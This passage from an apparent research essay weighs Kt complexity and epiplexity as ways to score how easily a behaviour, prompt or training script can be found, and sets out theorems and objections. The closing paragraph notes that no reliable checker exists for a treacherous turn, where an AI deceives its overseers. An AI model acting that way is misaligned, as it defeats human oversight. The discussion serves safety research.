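A single scale would let us compare a password, a prompt and a training script directly, and there are useful theorems about Kt. One extends the earlier argument that a probable behaviour has a short seed. Lu and Oliveira report that if a fast random process produces x with probability δ, then some program that can flip coins prints x reliably, and its length plus the logarithm of its running time is at most about 2·log2(1/δ). Under an unproved assumption, the factor of 2 disappears, even for programs without coin flips. So anything that random sampling produces easily is also close by this kind of measure.

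In another theorem, Achille and Soatto prove that past data can speed up a universal search by a factor of up to 2^I, where I is the number of bits of information the data share with the solution. Thirty shared bits can make the search about a billion times faster. This makes precise the idea that a demonstration or a pretrained model helps.

### Arguments against it

The same theorem shows why one number per behaviour is not enough, since the amount of searching needed depends on what the searcher already has. Silva proves that for searchers who see only a score, and under some further conditions, each bit of structure built into the search reduces the searching needed by at most one bit. A researcher who starts with a working script has thousands of bits of such structure.

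The logarithm also gives computation too little weight. Finzi and colleagues give 10^25 operations as roughly the training compute of Llama 3 70B, a large language model. This adds 83 bits to Kt, about as much as ten more characters of code. That weighting is fair for a blind search, because every extra bit of code doubles the number of programs to try. But a programmer can type ten characters in seconds, while very few people can pay for 10^25 operations. Kt would not fix the risk score for encrypted weights either, since keeping a 256-bit key secret lowers the score by only about 256 bits.

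Epiplexity depends on the time limit chosen, and a longer limit doesn't always raise it. In another experiment with Rule 54, it rose with the compute budget and then dropped abruptly once the budget was large enough for a model that simulated the rule step by step. It also describes a whole data set rather than one behaviour. In *Compositional Objectives*, Vivekananda, Bettadapura and Subramanian (2026) construct two internal representations with the same score on an approximation to epiplexity. A linear classifier can solve a task perfectly from one but performs only at chance level from the other.

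One can answer some of these objections by conditioning on everything the searcher has, as in Kt(x | weights, data, tools), and by including the computation the checks need. This gives a reasonable ranking for one searcher, but the ranking differs between an evaluator without demonstrations and an attacker who has them. It still doesn't predict what gradient descent will find, because Kt takes the minimum over every possible method. It also gives no usable answer for the treacherous turn, since universal search needs a fast and reliable checker and nobody has one for deception.
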